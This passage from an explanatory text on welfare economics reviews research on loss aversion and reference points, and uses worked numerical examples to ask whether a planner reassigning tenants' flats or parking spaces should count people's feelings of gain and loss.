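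Kermer and colleagues reply that people quickly come to regard what an experimenter gives them as their own, and that the students did expect the loss to hurt. They accept that the gift made the loss easy to explain away, but say the students failed to foresee how readily they would explain it away. A tenant who has to leave a flat after ten years has no such gift to think about. Kermer and colleagues also accept that large losses may hurt more than equal gains please, but expect people to overestimate the difference.

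In a review of research on loss aversion, Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) conclude that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to the loss aversion they show when deciding. If so, a planner who sees which tenants refuse gambles still cannot tell which of them would suffer most from a loss.

### Income, assets and other people's pay

Changes in income involve larger stakes than a coin toss. According to *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being*, Boyce and colleagues found in 2013 that income losses affected people's well-being more than equivalent gains did. Felt loss aversion would produce this result, but the standard model can too, without any reference point. If well-being is the logarithm of income, losing £10,000 lowers the well-being of a person on £30,000 by 1.4 times as much as gaining £10,000 raises it. Income losses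 also often come with illness, divorce or redundancy, which reduce well-being in other ways.

Comparing equal proportional changes removes the effect of a logarithmic curve. *A growing socioeconomic divide* (2019) does this with survey data on Americans' assets before and after the Great Recession. Losing half one's assets was associated with a rise of 0.08 standard deviations in felt financial strain, and doubling them with a fall of 0.04. The ratio of 2 is close to many estimates of λ from choices, but both effects are tiny. For people who lost or gained nearly all their assets, the figures were 0.55 and 0.32, a ratio of about 1.7. Financial strain is only one part of satisfaction.

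People can feel a loss even when nothing they own has changed. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) told a random selection of University of California employees about a new website that listed the pay of everyone at the university, then surveyed both these employees and employees who hadn't been told. Learning about the site doubled the share of employees who used it, and most new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

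Among employees who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation, those who had learned about the site were less satisfied with their pay and jobs, and more likely to say they would look for a new job. Employees above the median were no more satisfied than before. Employees were chosen at random to learn about the site, so differences in income or character do not explain this result.

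The pattern is consistent with employees using their colleagues' pay as a reference point and feeling losses but hardly any gains. It could also have arisen because low earners learned that their employer valued them less than they had thought, or that better pay was available, while high earners already knew where they stood. Card and colleagues also found that an employee's rank mattered more than the size of the pay differences. This is a problem for a planner, because nobody can rise in a ranking unless someone else falls. If a step down hurts more than a step up pleases, every change in rank lowers total satisfaction.

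O'Donoghue and Sprenger suggest that people may use several reference points at once, judging a salary against their past pay, their expectations and their peers' pay. If so, a score that compares each tenant's new flat only with their previous one would miss some of the satisfaction and dissatisfaction that a reassignment causes.

### Whether a planner should count gain-loss utility

O'Donoghue and Sprenger give reasons for and against counting people's feelings about gains and losses. If gains and losses bring real pleasure and pain, counting them seems natural. But small changes in an experiment's procedure can change what people regard as a loss, and it is hard to see why a planner should give weight to something so easily changed. People may also fail to foresee how quickly they will get used to a new situation, and so act as if losses mattered more than they do.

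Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, treat whether gain-loss utility counts toward welfare as an ethical judgement the planner must make. They write welfare as intrinsic utility plus π times gain-loss utility, where π is 1 if the planner accepts gain-loss utility as a genuine preference and 0 if the planner regards it as a bias. They then ask which policies are good under both judgements.

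Suppose Ben rents storage space at £6 a square metre. An area of x square metres is intrinsically worth 10x − x²/2 pounds to him, so without a reference point he would do best to rent 4 square metres. He has a reference area r, and each square metre below it feels like a loss of £2. The table shows how much he rents and how well off he is after paying the rent under each judgement.

| Reference area r | Area rented | Welfare if π = 0 | Welfare if π = 1 |
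|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | £6 | £2 |
| 7 | 6 | £6 | £4 |
| 6 | 6 | £6 | £6 |
| 5 | 5 | £7.50 | £7.50 |
| 4 | 4 | £8 | £8 |

Lowering the reference point never makes Ben worse off in either column. Between 8 and 6 it does not change what he rents, but it reduces his sense of loss, which matters only if π = 1. Below 6 it also stops him from renting more space than is good for him, which is a benefit even if π = 0. Reck and Seibold prove that, in a broad class of models, a change in the reference point that is good under one judgement is never bad under the other. The proof assumes that sensitivity does not diminish.

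The choice of π can determine whether a price increase raises or lowers welfare. Suppose r is 8 and the government adds a tax of £2 a square metre, then returns the revenue to Ben as a fixed sum. He rents 4 square metres instead of 6. If π = 0, his welfare rises from £6 to £8, because the tax corrects a mistake. If π = 1, his welfare falls from £2 to £0, because he is 4 square metres below his reference point instead of 2.

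Reck and Seibold apply the theory to retirement in Germany, where many people stop work exactly at the official "normal" retirement age, even without a financial reason to do so. Raising that age lowers the amount of leisure people regard as normal. In a model with loss aversion for leisure only, this improves welfare under both judgements. The case for paying people to retire later depends on π, because large payments would be justified if early retirement is a mistake, but not if it reflects a genuine dislike of losing leisure.

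Taken literally, the simple model implies that the government should set the normal retirement age as high as possible. Reck and Seibold do not recommend this. People may also have a reference point for spending, and if its effect is strong enough, raising the age eventually lowers welfare. A very high age might also lose its influence, because nobody would regard it as normal.

Their result about reference points is less useful when an authority assigns resources directly. Tenants who are assigned a flat make no choice that could be corrected, so if π = 0, changing their reference point has no effect on their welfare. Moving a resource from one agent to another is also a different kind of policy, and the judgements about it can conflict. For example, the parking space has an intrinsic value of £100 to Ana, who holds it, and £130 to Ben. The table shows how moving it to Ben changes total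 welfare before any payment, with η = 1 unless stated otherwise.

| What the planner counts | Ben's gain | Ana's loss | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic utility only | £130 | £100 | +£30 |
| Gain-loss utility too, λ = 2 | £260 | £300 | −£40 |
| Gain-loss utility too, λ = 1 | £260 | £200 | +£60 |
| Gain-loss utility too, λ = 2 and η = 0.1 | £143 | £120 | +£23 |

A planner who counts gain-loss utility should move the space only if λ is below 1.6, which corresponds to k = 1.3. The pooled estimates of k from choices are all above 1.3, though one is only 1.31. Kermer and colleagues' results leave open whether felt loss aversion is as strong as the loss aversion estimated from choices. A planner can therefore take Ana's feelings seriously and still reject a λ that comes from her choices.

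The total also depends on how long the feelings of gain or loss last. In the last row of the table, Ana and Ben will use the space for ten years but get used to the change after one. Their feelings of gain or loss then apply for only a tenth of the time, so moving the space raises the total even with λ = 2. To use the score in this way, an authority would have to ask tenants how satisfied they are soon after a move and again some years later.
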